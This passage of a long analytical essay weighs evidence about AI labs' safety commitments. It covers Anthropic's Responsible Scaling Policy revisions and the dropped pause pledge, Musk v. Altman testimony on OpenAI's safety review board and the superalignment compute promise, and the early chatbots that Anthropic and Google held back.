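A redline is a copy of a revised document that marks every change from the previous version. Among the labs in Zhu's study, only Anthropic has published redlines. He lists them for five of its eight revisions (seven in his text). Anthropic did not publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision.

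Zhu examined the redline between versions 3.0 and 3.1 to see what the format adds. He found five material changes, all marked in the redline. Anthropic's written summaries omitted one and only partly described another. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) described version 3.1 as two minor clarifications that did not significantly change the substance, along with smaller edits for style. Zhu coded four of the five changes as weakenings. Both descriptions could be reasonable, because Zhu counts a change as material if it alters a single commitment, while Anthropic was describing the policy as a whole. Readers can use the redline to judge the changes themselves.

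Redlines also have limits, because they mark a corrected typo the same way as a deleted promise. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, so a redline would have marked nearly everything, and readers would also have needed a list of the important changes.

### Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic did announce the most disputed change in version 3.0. The first version, from September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stricter safeguards as models became more capable. Anthropic wrote in that policy that following this scheme "implies that we commit to pause the scaling" of models, or delay releasing them, whenever the company couldn't keep up with the required safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training".

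In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic replaced the general pause sentence with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place immediately. In the changelog, Anthropic said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Zhu codes this change as a silent weakening. The changelog was partly accurate, because version 2.2 still contained a promise to pause training if a model became too capable for the security in place. But readers wouldn't have learned from it that the pause commitment had become narrower. The silent revision rate counts this case as an omission, though saying that a commitment has been maintained could mislead readers more than saying nothing.

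Both early versions also had an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the 2023 clause as covering only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The broader 2024 clause allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

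Under version 3.0, Anthropic commits to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if its competitors all have strong safety measures and it needs time to match them. Most of the stricter safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry. Version 3.1 added that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the reason for the change. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

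Anthropic also wrote that the previous policy had required it to keep risks acceptable "without regard to" what other developers did. This is inaccurate because it leaves out the escape clause. The mistake makes the old policy look more rigid, which strengthens the case for replacing it, but also makes Anthropic's retreat look bigger than it was.

### The dispute over what Anthropic had promised

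Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0. In 2023 he had helped METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) gave his own account and stressed that he wasn't speaking for the company. He recalled that the original aims were to push labs to build safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could adopt, and to build agreement about the risks, and that a substantial voluntary pause was "not a core goal".

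Texts from the time partly support Karnofsky. METR's first post on such policies, which he quotes, allowed a developer to keep going in some circumstances if others were racing ahead. The developer would first have had to exhaust other ways of preventing the danger, and would also have had to tell its staff, its board and governments that its work was no longer safe. In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a reader pointed to an earlier essay on "if-then" commitments, which described developers delaying their models "if needed" until safeguards were ready. The reader thought it would be odd if this meant only when other developers were delaying too.

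Karnofsky was describing what he had intended, which may differ from what Anthropic led people to expect. Critics have good evidence from the time about those expectations. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reproduces comments by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who told a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and quoted the 2023 text as proof. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move. Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise to pause unilaterally, and writes that "Anthropic is responsible for that". His concession is strong evidence because he is defending the change.

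Oliver Habryka, a critic whom Mowshowitz also quotes, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Without notes or messages to confirm them, these memories deserve the same caution as John Dean's memories of the White House.

Critics' memories of what they predicted also need checking. After the change, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his pessimism about AI, asked for credit for having called the policy empty. In the comments on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* at LessWrong, a reader willing to give him credit asked where he had said so beforehand.

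News reports also made the old policy sound stricter than it was. The policy required particular safeguards, but Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic would have stopped training past a threshold unless it could be "certain" of safety.

Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the change. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, but credits it for admitting this openly and in advance. Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, argued that the policy had always focused too much on distant catastrophes and too little on harm from existing products. Williams and Freund, who had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, were concerned at first but became more positive, partly because it had kept its existing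 safeguards and promised regular reports on its models' risks.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, critics released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of using "safety branding" to court investors while it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #86* that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, led the statement and that more than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November. The signatories include scientists and legal scholars, but also founders of other AI companies, who may have commercial reasons to dislike Anthropic.

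The claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges is well supported, but "quietly" doesn't fit the best-known example. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers cite the decision to drop the unilateral pause commitments. Anthropic published its reasons the day that decision took effect, and newspapers covered it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* warned in March that loosened commitments would speed up AI development and encourage more loosening. "Quietly" does fit the 27 silent changes Zhu counted and the removal of radiological and nuclear risks from the policy. Williams and Freund found no explanation for that removal in version 3.0.

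### Web archives and policy monitors

These comparisons are possible only if someone has kept the old text. Labs often keep earlier versions on their own websites, but Zhu had to get 14 of his files from the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves dated copies of web pages. Two of these copies show that by 28 March 2025 Meta had changed the text of version 1.1 of its framework without changing the version number. The new text dropped the words "match or" from its description of the models it covered, so it no longer applied to a model that only matched the best existing ones. Without the archived copies, an outsider would have been unlikely to notice the change.

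An archived copy shows what a page contained when the archiving software visited, so two differing copies can establish only that the page changed between visits. Copies of OpenAI's March 2025 statement on safety could show whether the company edited its passage on GPT-2 after Mowshowitz quoted it. But archives are incomplete. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, written to meet its legal obligations, and the latest version lists the changes since the first. Zhu could not check that list because he could not retrieve the three earlier versions, which were no longer on the portal that hosts the document.

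The Midas Project, a non-profit, runs AI Policy Watchtower, a monitor that logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. A monitor can alert people soon after a change, while an archive is more useful for questions that arise years later. Zhu used trackers only to find possible versions, then confirmed each one from the developer's own pages or from archived copies. He also published a hash of every file, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. The hashes can't reveal an edit that a lab made before anyone saved the page.

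### Motives and practice

Even a complete set of old versions wouldn't show why a lab changed its policy. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to stop. It said in the changelog that the dangers in question didn't warrant protection against such insiders. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections the same month. Karnofsky later wrote that some people had believed the company was aiming to stop even skilled employees from stealing a model, and that this goal would have been unrealistic in the time available. He doesn't say that lack of time caused the revision, and both explanations could be true. Drafts and messages from that spring might show which reason came first.

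The timing of version 3.0 also raises the possibility that Anthropic changed a rule because it was about to break it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept a higher one. However, Karnofsky recalls pushing for the new policy for about a year, which old planning documents could confirm.

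Karnofsky also wrote that the old policy had put "distortive pressure" on Anthropic's risk assessments. Williams and Freund explain that declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it. If that pressure affected the results, some of Anthropic's earlier reports that its models were below the thresholds may be less reliable than they looked, even if the company followed the written procedure.

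The text of a framework also doesn't show whether a lab followed it. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The new version of the policy lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, which Anthropic said would avoid rushed work. Someone comparing the two versions would have seen the longer interval but not the missed deadline or the weaker tests. An outsider would have needed Anthropic's test logs to check whether its list of lapses was complete.

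## Sworn testimony and internal documents about OpenAI

Outsiders seldom see a lab's test logs or internal messages unless someone leaks them or a court orders the lab to hand them over. Both have happened at OpenAI. Elon Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued in 2024, accusing the company of abandoning the charitable mission he had funded. The case, Musk v. Altman, went to trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in *The New Yorker* that April. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026), they drew on memos by OpenAI staff, including co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who left to co-found Anthropic.

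A witness who lies under oath risks prosecution, and the other side's lawyers can ask follow-up questions and produce old documents. Journalists can reach more people, including some who will talk only anonymously, but readers can't question those people or see the journalists' notes.

Much of the useful material in the lawsuit concerned November 2023, when OpenAI's directors fired Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They reinstated him within days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in July 2025 to hand over documents about the firing. Before the trial, the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence, according to Techyes (2026). These included parts of several depositions, the sworn interviews that lawyers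 conduct before a trial.

Some of the documents are valuable because nobody wrote them for outsiders. Fortune (2026) quotes a text exchange from the few days when Altman was out of office. He asked Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", and she replied, "Sam this is very bad."

Questions about Altman's candour partly concerned what he had said about the Deployment Safety Board, an internal panel that OpenAI and Microsoft set up to review potentially risky models before release. Witnesses and journalists have described three episodes involving the panel, which news reports sometimes conflate.

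### The three GPT-4 features

In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, the company's next large model. Helen Toner, a director who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, reportedly asked for the paperwork and learned that the panel had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. The summary includes no reply from Altman.

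Toner could make this check because Altman's claim was specific, the panel kept records, and as a director she was entitled to ask for them. She could not have checked a vaguer claim in the same way, such as that OpenAI had been careful with the new features.

The paperwork could show what the panel had approved, but not what Altman had told the directors. Toner would have found the same paperwork if he had said that all three features had gone to the panel and the directors had misunderstood him to mean that all three had passed. Minutes or a recording of the meeting would help establish what he said. Even if he did say "approved", a staff member might have wrongly told him that they were. An email sent to Altman before the meeting, listing the two features still awaiting approval, would be much stronger evidence that he knew the claim was false.

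### GPT-4 Turbo and the legal department

In a video deposition that the jury saw on 6 May 2026, Murati said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the safety panel. A lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*), and she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). According to the news site Tokenfeed, Murati had contacted Jason Kwon, the company's senior lawyer, and then made sure the model went through the panel anyway.

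Peters reported that Altman had "lied", while Harrison Dupré wrote that he had "incorrectly" told Murati about the lawyers' view. The second wording is safer because Murati could know from Kwon that the statement was wrong, but could not know directly whether Altman had invented it or misunderstood something Kwon said. Messages between Altman and Kwon from that week might show which happened.

Her account is still better evidence than most recollections. She checked the claim at the time with the person whose opinion was in question. Her account also goes back at least to the autumn of 2023, before she left OpenAI and started a competing company. Sutskever wrote a memo to the directors that autumn with a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", and he illustrated it with screenshots she had given him.

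Sutskever could not confirm this account firsthand, though. In his October 2025 deposition, which a forum user posted in part as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked how he knew about what she called "the Turbo matter". He said he had never spoken to Kwon about it and didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo, a faster version of GPT-4, had gone through the panel or whether Altman had opposed a review. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said, though at the time he had thought he did.

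Toner's testimony conflicts with Murati's on what happened next. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*, Toner's concerns grew when OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 without a review by the panel, after Altman had told the directors that the model didn't need one. If Toner and Murati were discussing the same model, as Eddy's questions suggest, they can both be right only if the review came after the release or covered a different version. Murati was closer to the process, while Toner depended on the information that reached the directors. The panel's dated record of the review would resolve the conflict.

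Musk's lawyer Steven Molo nevertheless asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, to assume that Altman had released the model without a review and had falsely said it didn't need one. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. His opinion about what directors should do is reasonable, but it is not evidence that OpenAI skipped the review.

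### Microsoft's test in India

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the safety panel's approval. Tasha McCauley, another OpenAI director, learned of it by chance when an employee asked her, as she left a meeting, whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefing the directors. Farrow and Marantz, who report this, also quote Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, as saying the incident was "kind of completely ignored". Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* reproduces much of their article, including this account, with his own, mostly hostile, comments on Altman.

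In this case, Microsoft went ahead with the test without a review, and OpenAI had advised against it, according to the Indian newspaper Madhyamam. Altman is accused of not telling the directors about it. That matters only if he knew about the test when he briefed them, and Madhyamam also reports that nobody told OpenAI's leadership at the time. A dated message informing him of the test would therefore be better evidence about his candour than any document about the test itself.

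Microsoft's accounts changed as well. In February 2023, a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models in India in late 2020". This may be accurate, since GPT-4 didn't exist in 2020, but it left out the newer model that Microsoft had tested there only months before. Frank Shaw, another spokesperson, later told the New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4. According to Madhyamam, Microsoft afterwards confirmed that they had. Shaw may not have lied, since in a company of Microsoft's size he may have asked a team that didn't know, which would be a case of structural secrecy. Either way, even a firm denial from a press office is weak evidence until someone has checked the logs.

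Piedmont Exedra's account merges these stories in a single sentence about "ChatGPT-4", which reports Toner's concern that the directors "did not know about it beforehand" and her discovery that Microsoft had released a version without approval. OpenAI released the product ChatGPT in November 2022 and the model GPT-4 in March 2023, and it isn't clear which release surprised the directors.

Altman reportedly overstated what the panel had approved in the three-features episode, misstated a lawyer's opinion in the Turbo episode, and did not mention another company's test in the India episode. None of these episodes shows that Altman released GPT-4 without a safety review, though someone who merged them could easily conclude that he did.

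### Sutskever's memos

In 2023 Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it to the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, because he thought they should dismiss Altman. He used a disappearing email. He testified that he was worried about leaks, and that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

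Sutskever's precaution could have destroyed the best record of why the directors acted, but copies survived. He had written a second memo in the same way, about OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. During his deposition, he confirmed that his lawyers had a copy. Musk's lawyers complained that nobody had given it to them, and Sutskever's lawyer answered that they had never asked for it. A magistrate judge ordered Sutskever to produce the memo, and the trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, upheld that order on 31 October 2025, according to MLex (2025). A legal hold, the duty to preserve records that may matter to a lawsuit, can't recover a message that has already deleted itself, so the court needed someone to have kept a copy.

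Historians would distinguish the memo, which is an argument, from the screenshots of messages in it, which are contemporaneous records, though someone chose where to crop them. Sutskever compiled the memo after D'Angelo, as best Sutskever recalled, asked him whether he had screenshots. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had been waiting until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". He had no reason to include messages in which Altman insisted on a safety review, if any existed.

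Murati was the source of nearly all the screenshots and of the memo's claims that Y Combinator, a company that funds start-ups, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour and that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. Sutskever did not check either story with the people concerned. When Eddy asked why, Sutskever said, "It didn't occur to me." He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to several colleagues, but he didn't know whether they had.

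Murati and Sutskever were a single source on the Turbo episode, but the directors heard similar concerns from both and might have counted them as two. An outsider who counts Murati, Sutskever and Toner as three independent witnesses may be making the same mistake, since Toner received Sutskever's memo.

### Computing power for the superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to find ways for humans to control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date". Four people who worked on or closely with the team told Farrow and Marantz, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that the team got between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. One researcher added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips.

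The two figures can't be compared directly because OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, while the insiders estimated a share of the company's total, which was growing. If, hypothetically, OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and 400 a year later, the promise would be worth 20 units, or 5% of the later total. A team with 1–2% of the later total would have 4 to 8 units, which is 20–40% of what OpenAI promised. If the estimate referred to the original 100 units, the team would have 1 to 2 units, or 5–10% of what OpenAI promised.

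OpenAI also gave the team four years, so it might have planned to deliver most of the computing power later. But when Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she said this, the shortfall was not just a matter of timing, and at least one senior executive thought OpenAI had promised something it couldn't deliver. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024, less than a year after announcing it.

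The team's researchers believed that OpenAI was reserving its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes that, but its denial, as Mowshowitz quotes it from the article, doesn't address the estimate of 1–2%, so the company could be right about the hardware and still have broken the promise.

Leike's description of the team as "a pretty effective retention tool" is a claim about why OpenAI created it. He now works for Anthropic, a competitor, and seeing what came of the promise may also have made him more cynical about it. Better evidence would be emails from the spring of 2023 in which executives discussed how many researchers the promise might keep.

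The trial added little on this subject. Rosie Campbell, a former member of another OpenAI safety team, told the jury about the closure of both teams and said it would be difficult to achieve the company's mission without their work. This was her opinion of what the closures meant, and it did not address how much computing power anyone had received. OpenAI's monthly records of how it allocated computing power, together with its definition of "secured", would largely settle whether it kept the promise before it closed the team.

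### Conflicting records of a vote and a conversation

Farrow and Marantz also found two conflicting records of the same vote. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, was an OpenAI director when the company created a profit-making arm with a cap on investors' returns. He objected that the plan severely undervalued the nonprofit that would own the new arm. According to notes from the time, he voted against the plan, and a lawyer for the board then said that his dissent "might be a flag to investigate further" whether the new structure was legitimate. The official minutes record his vote as an abstention, apparently without his consent. OpenAI gave the reporters the minutes and told them that several employees remember him abstaining.

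Minutes are usually given more weight than private notes because they are the formal record and directors normally get a chance to correct them. But these minutes can't be used to test the accusation that someone changed Karnofsky's vote against into an abstention, because they would record an abstention either way. If the employees had read the minutes before the reporters asked, their memories may not be independent evidence.

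The notes have weaknesses too. The passage that Mowshowitz quotes doesn't identify who took them. Amodei kept notes on his disputes with Altman, and he is Karnofsky's brother-in-law, so it would matter if he took these. The notes may also end too early. Karnofsky might have voted against the plan, listened to the lawyer's warning and then agreed to abstain. In that case, both records would be accurate, but about different parts of the discussion.

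Farrow and Marantz describe the change as a potential falsification of business records, but the evidence Mowshowitz quotes doesn't establish that. Drafts of the minutes with the date of each edit, or any email in which Karnofsky approved or corrected the minutes, would show whether the wording changed and who changed it. The lawyer's notes would also help, though the company could probably keep them confidential.

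A document can also confirm only part of a story. Amodei recalled that, during negotiations with Microsoft, his most important demand was to protect a clause in OpenAI's charter about stopping competition and helping another project close to AGI. He then found that the draft agreement let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. When he confronted Altman, Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud. Altman says he doesn't remember this. The agreement would prove that the provision was there, but only a witness or a note could show that Altman denied it. Because Amodei now runs one of OpenAI's main competitors, the colleague who reportedly confirmed the provision to Altman directly would be a more useful witness.

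### The WilmerHale review

After Altman's return, two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, formed a special committee to examine his dismissal. They hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed Sutskever and other witnesses. In principle, this was a check that outsiders could not make, because the investigators could see internal documents and question those involved. OpenAI published a summary of the results in March 2024. WilmerHale reportedly wrote no report and gave its findings orally.

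Accounts conflict about who heard the oral briefings. Altman told Farrow and Marantz he believed that all the directors who joined after his reinstatement had received them. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors said that questions about the review's integrity might make another investigation necessary. If someone had kept a list of who attended, both Altman's belief and the anonymous denial would be easy to check.

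Lawyers sometimes avoid writing a report because an opponent in a lawsuit may demand it, so the lack of a written report doesn't prove that WilmerHale found something embarrassing. But without one, outsiders can't tell which questions the firm asked, which witnesses disagreed or how it handled those disagreements.

Taylor and Summers nevertheless used the review in a policy argument. On 26 May 2024, Toner and McCauley drew on their time at OpenAI to argue in *The Economist* that AI companies can't be trusted to govern themselves and that governments should regulate them. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine within days. They cited WilmerHale's finding that the earlier directors had not dismissed Altman over product safety or the pace of development, and said the review had rejected the idea that any safety concern required replacing him.

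WilmerHale's finding was about the board's motive for dismissing Altman, and it is compatible with much of what the former directors have said. Toner testified that the grounds included a lack of "honesty and candor" and "resistance to board oversight". She could have voted on those grounds without thinking any product was dangerous. But she also testified that Altman had failed to give the directors "candid and complete information about the safety risks". Whether false statements about safety reviews count as a concern about safety or about honesty depends on how those terms are defined, and readers would need WilmerHale's reasoning to know which definitions it used.

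The finding also does little to rebut the lesson the former directors drew. Even if they fired Altman purely for dishonesty, their experience might still suggest that a company's directors can't oversee its safety work when they can't rely on its chief executive. Whether that justifies regulation also depends on other companies and on how well regulators would do.

The trial didn't test the review either. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Gonzalez Rogers allowed witnesses to say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the dismissal, but not that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation on which the company relied. She also excluded the press release about the results. She reasoned that describing the investigation would require a "mini-trial on the investigation itself". She did not find that WilmerHale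 had done its work badly.

### What the trial could and could not establish

The opposing lawyers chose most of what the public saw. Musk's side wanted the documents that made Altman look worst, and OpenAI's side wanted the ones that made Musk look worst. At the end of Sutskever's deposition, Eddy objected that Musk's lawyers had been showing Sutskever exhibits in which they had already highlighted passages. Each side's selection can correct the other's when both care about a fact, but neither side had much reason to show the jury a routine safety review that went well. Three disputed episodes are therefore weak evidence of how often the safety panel did its job. Toner thought the panel's procedures became "less slapdash" over time, although she still had concerns about its "fragility" when she testified.

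Nearly every witness also had an interest in the outcome. Musk owns a competing AI company, xAI, and Gonzalez Rogers ruled that his possible financial incentives were "directly at issue". Murati and Sutskever had founded competitors too, and Toner and McCauley were defending the most controversial decision of their time as directors. Sutskever also had reasons to favor OpenAI. He still held a financial stake in the company, which had grown in value since he left, and he thought it was probably paying his legal fees. Witnesses with an interest can still tell the truth, and Murati's evidence is persuasive mostly because she reported checking with Kwon, which he could confirm or deny.

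Musk's own account of the past also held up badly under questioning. He presented himself in court as a leading advocate for AI safety, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* reports that OpenAI's lawyer showed him documents that contradicted his testimony. He was also confronted with having called OpenAI's safety team "jackasses", and admitted that he didn't know what "safety cards" were, though xAI issues them. Eddy used old emails to show that he had known about OpenAI's plan for a profit-making subsidiary and had called himself "supportive in spirit".

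OpenAI (2025) wrote in a court filing that Musk quit after the other founders refused to give him control or merge OpenAI into Tesla. The filing is an argument by an interested party, but even Mowshowitz, who thinks that Altman often lies, finds Altman's account of these events more accurate than Musk's.

Altman also answered questions about his record under oath. Musk's lawyers cited testimony by Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Cross-examination is better at exposing contradictions than explaining them, because a lawyer who has obtained a damaging answer has no reason to ask whether there was an innocent cause.

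Most people learned about the testimony from news reports, which added errors. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports Murati recalling that Musk was "creating chaos" among the executives. The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* attributes the chaos to Altman. The second version is much more likely, since Musk had left the board years before the events she was describing. From 4 May, people could check such reports against the court's live audio stream of the trial, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026) announced. However, the court has released the depositions only in part.

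The verdict doesn't resolve any of the disputes about safety. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. OpenAI can't fairly cite this result as proof that Altman told the truth about the safety panel, nor can critics treat the testimony against him as a finding that he lied. Even a verdict on the merits might not have settled these disputes, because the jury could have decided what OpenAI owed its donors without deciding what Altman told Murati about a lawyer's opinion.

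The sworn accounts can still be useful in later disputes. MLex (2026) reported on 21 May that a magistrate judge in New York had ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs in a group of copyright lawsuits the depositions of Altman, Brockman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. One purpose was to let the plaintiffs compare the depositions with what the same witnesses say later. If Altman or Brockman describes the same events differently in the copyright cases, a lawyer can question him about the difference.

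## Claims of caution and incident reports tested against public traces

Most safety decisions never lead to a lawsuit, but outsiders can still check a lab's account of them against public traces, such as dated research papers, saved copies of a chatbot's instructions and reports from people who tried a model early. In the cases below, a claim is supported if traces that don't depend on the lab's later account agree with it, contradicted if they conflict with it, and uncheckable if nothing public could show it to be false, though an uncheckable claim may well be true.

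### Anthropic's unreleased chatbot

Anthropic says it had a working chatbot months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and chose not to release it. It gave an early account in *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, writing that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research rather than public deployment. It added that it had since begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

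Public evidence supports the claim that Anthropic had a chat assistant before ChatGPT came out and did not release it in 2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., April 2022) describes a chat assistant built at Anthropic. The paper doesn't use the name Claude, so it can't confirm that the assistant was Claude. But it shows that Anthropic could build such a system more than seven months before ChatGPT came out, and the company had no public chatbot that year.

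Anthropic's account of why it held Claude back became more definite over time. The 2023 post mentioned the decision while explaining that Anthropic did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. In *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile, Perrigo wrote that chief executive Dario Amodei had held Claude back for more safety testing and to avoid setting off a race. Amodei told him, "I suspect it was the right thing to do," but added that it was "not totally clear-cut". On a podcast reported by NDTV in February 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic had worried about starting "an arms race", that waiting had been "very commercially expensive", and that the world had probably gained a few months.

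However, the race motive wasn't invented later, since the 2023 post also warned that rapid progress could trigger races in which companies deployed untrustworthy systems. In another recollection written later, an outsider says Amodei described a similar policy to him in late October 2022, before ChatGPT, under which Anthropic would build leading models but let others release first.

Amodei said on the podcast that the decision was "well documented". That fairly describes the event, but the public documents about the motive are Anthropic's own post and interviews with its staff, which may all go back to the same few people. Singh's Open Magazine article *Anthropic* (2026) describes employees discussing on Slack whether to release the model, but doesn't quote any of their messages.

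Money is the main rival explanation. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, led a $580 million investment in Anthropic in April 2022, according to Singh. With that money and a staff of about 50, Anthropic had little need to sell anything that summer. FTX collapsed in November. In the EA Forum discussion of *Anthropic core views on AI safety*, a commenter recalled that Claude's first limited deployment came about two months after FTX went bankrupt and a month before Google invested.

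The timing of Anthropic's launch in early 2023 fits both explanations. If the company had been trying to prevent a race, it had much less reason to wait once ChatGPT had started one, and if it needed money, it also had a reason to launch then. The most useful evidence would be a Slack message from the summer of 2022 by someone who wanted to release the model and had to be talked out of it.

Some readers also doubted that the launch fitted Anthropic's stated policy. One commenter on *Anthropic's core views on AI safety* had heard from an employee that the company wanted to stay near the front in capabilities but not lead, to avoid speeding up the race. Yet if the gap with public models had only become "smaller", Claude was apparently still ahead of them when deployment began. The commenter suggested that Claude might have been ahead of public models but not other labs' private ones. OpenAI's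 release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the same day Anthropic formally introduced Claude, supports this guess.

Amodei's estimate that the world gained a few months depends on what would have happened otherwise. Perrigo puts Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back about three months before ChatGPT's release, so an immediate launch would have started the race about three months earlier. The gain would be smaller if Anthropic had needed weeks to prepare a launch, or if news of Claude made OpenAI hurry. Hao and Warzel (2023) reported in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* that OpenAI's leaders decided to release ChatGPT after word spread inside the company that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If so, Claude influenced the race even though Anthropic kept it private.

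### Google's slow start

Google also had chatbots before ChatGPT. It announced Meena in January 2020 and LaMDA in May 2021. In August 2022 it began letting small groups of Americans try LaMDA in a restricted app, so its caution did not rule out all public access.

In its post about Meena, Google said it wasn't releasing a demonstration because of safety and bias challenges. This is better evidence of motive than anything public about Claude, because Google gave the reason at the time, almost three years before ChatGPT made the decision look like a missed commercial opportunity.

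Later reporting partly confirms Google's account. Kruppa and Schechner (2023) wrote in *How Google Became Cautious of AI and Gave Microsoft an Opening* that two of the engineers behind Meena, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pushed Google to release it. Executives refused, saying it didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. The two engineers left in 2021 and founded the rival chatbot company Character.AI. They had a reason to portray Google as timid, but little reason to make up a concern for safety and fairness on its behalf.

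After ChatGPT appeared, Google's leaders emphasised a different risk, damage to the company's reputation. Elias (2022) reported for CNBC that Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that this risk meant Google had to be more conservative than a small start-up. Protecting users and protecting a company's reputation are overlapping reasons for caution, since a chatbot that invents medical advice can hurt both. But a company that cares mostly about its reputation may become less cautious once a competitor has shown that the public will forgive mistakes.

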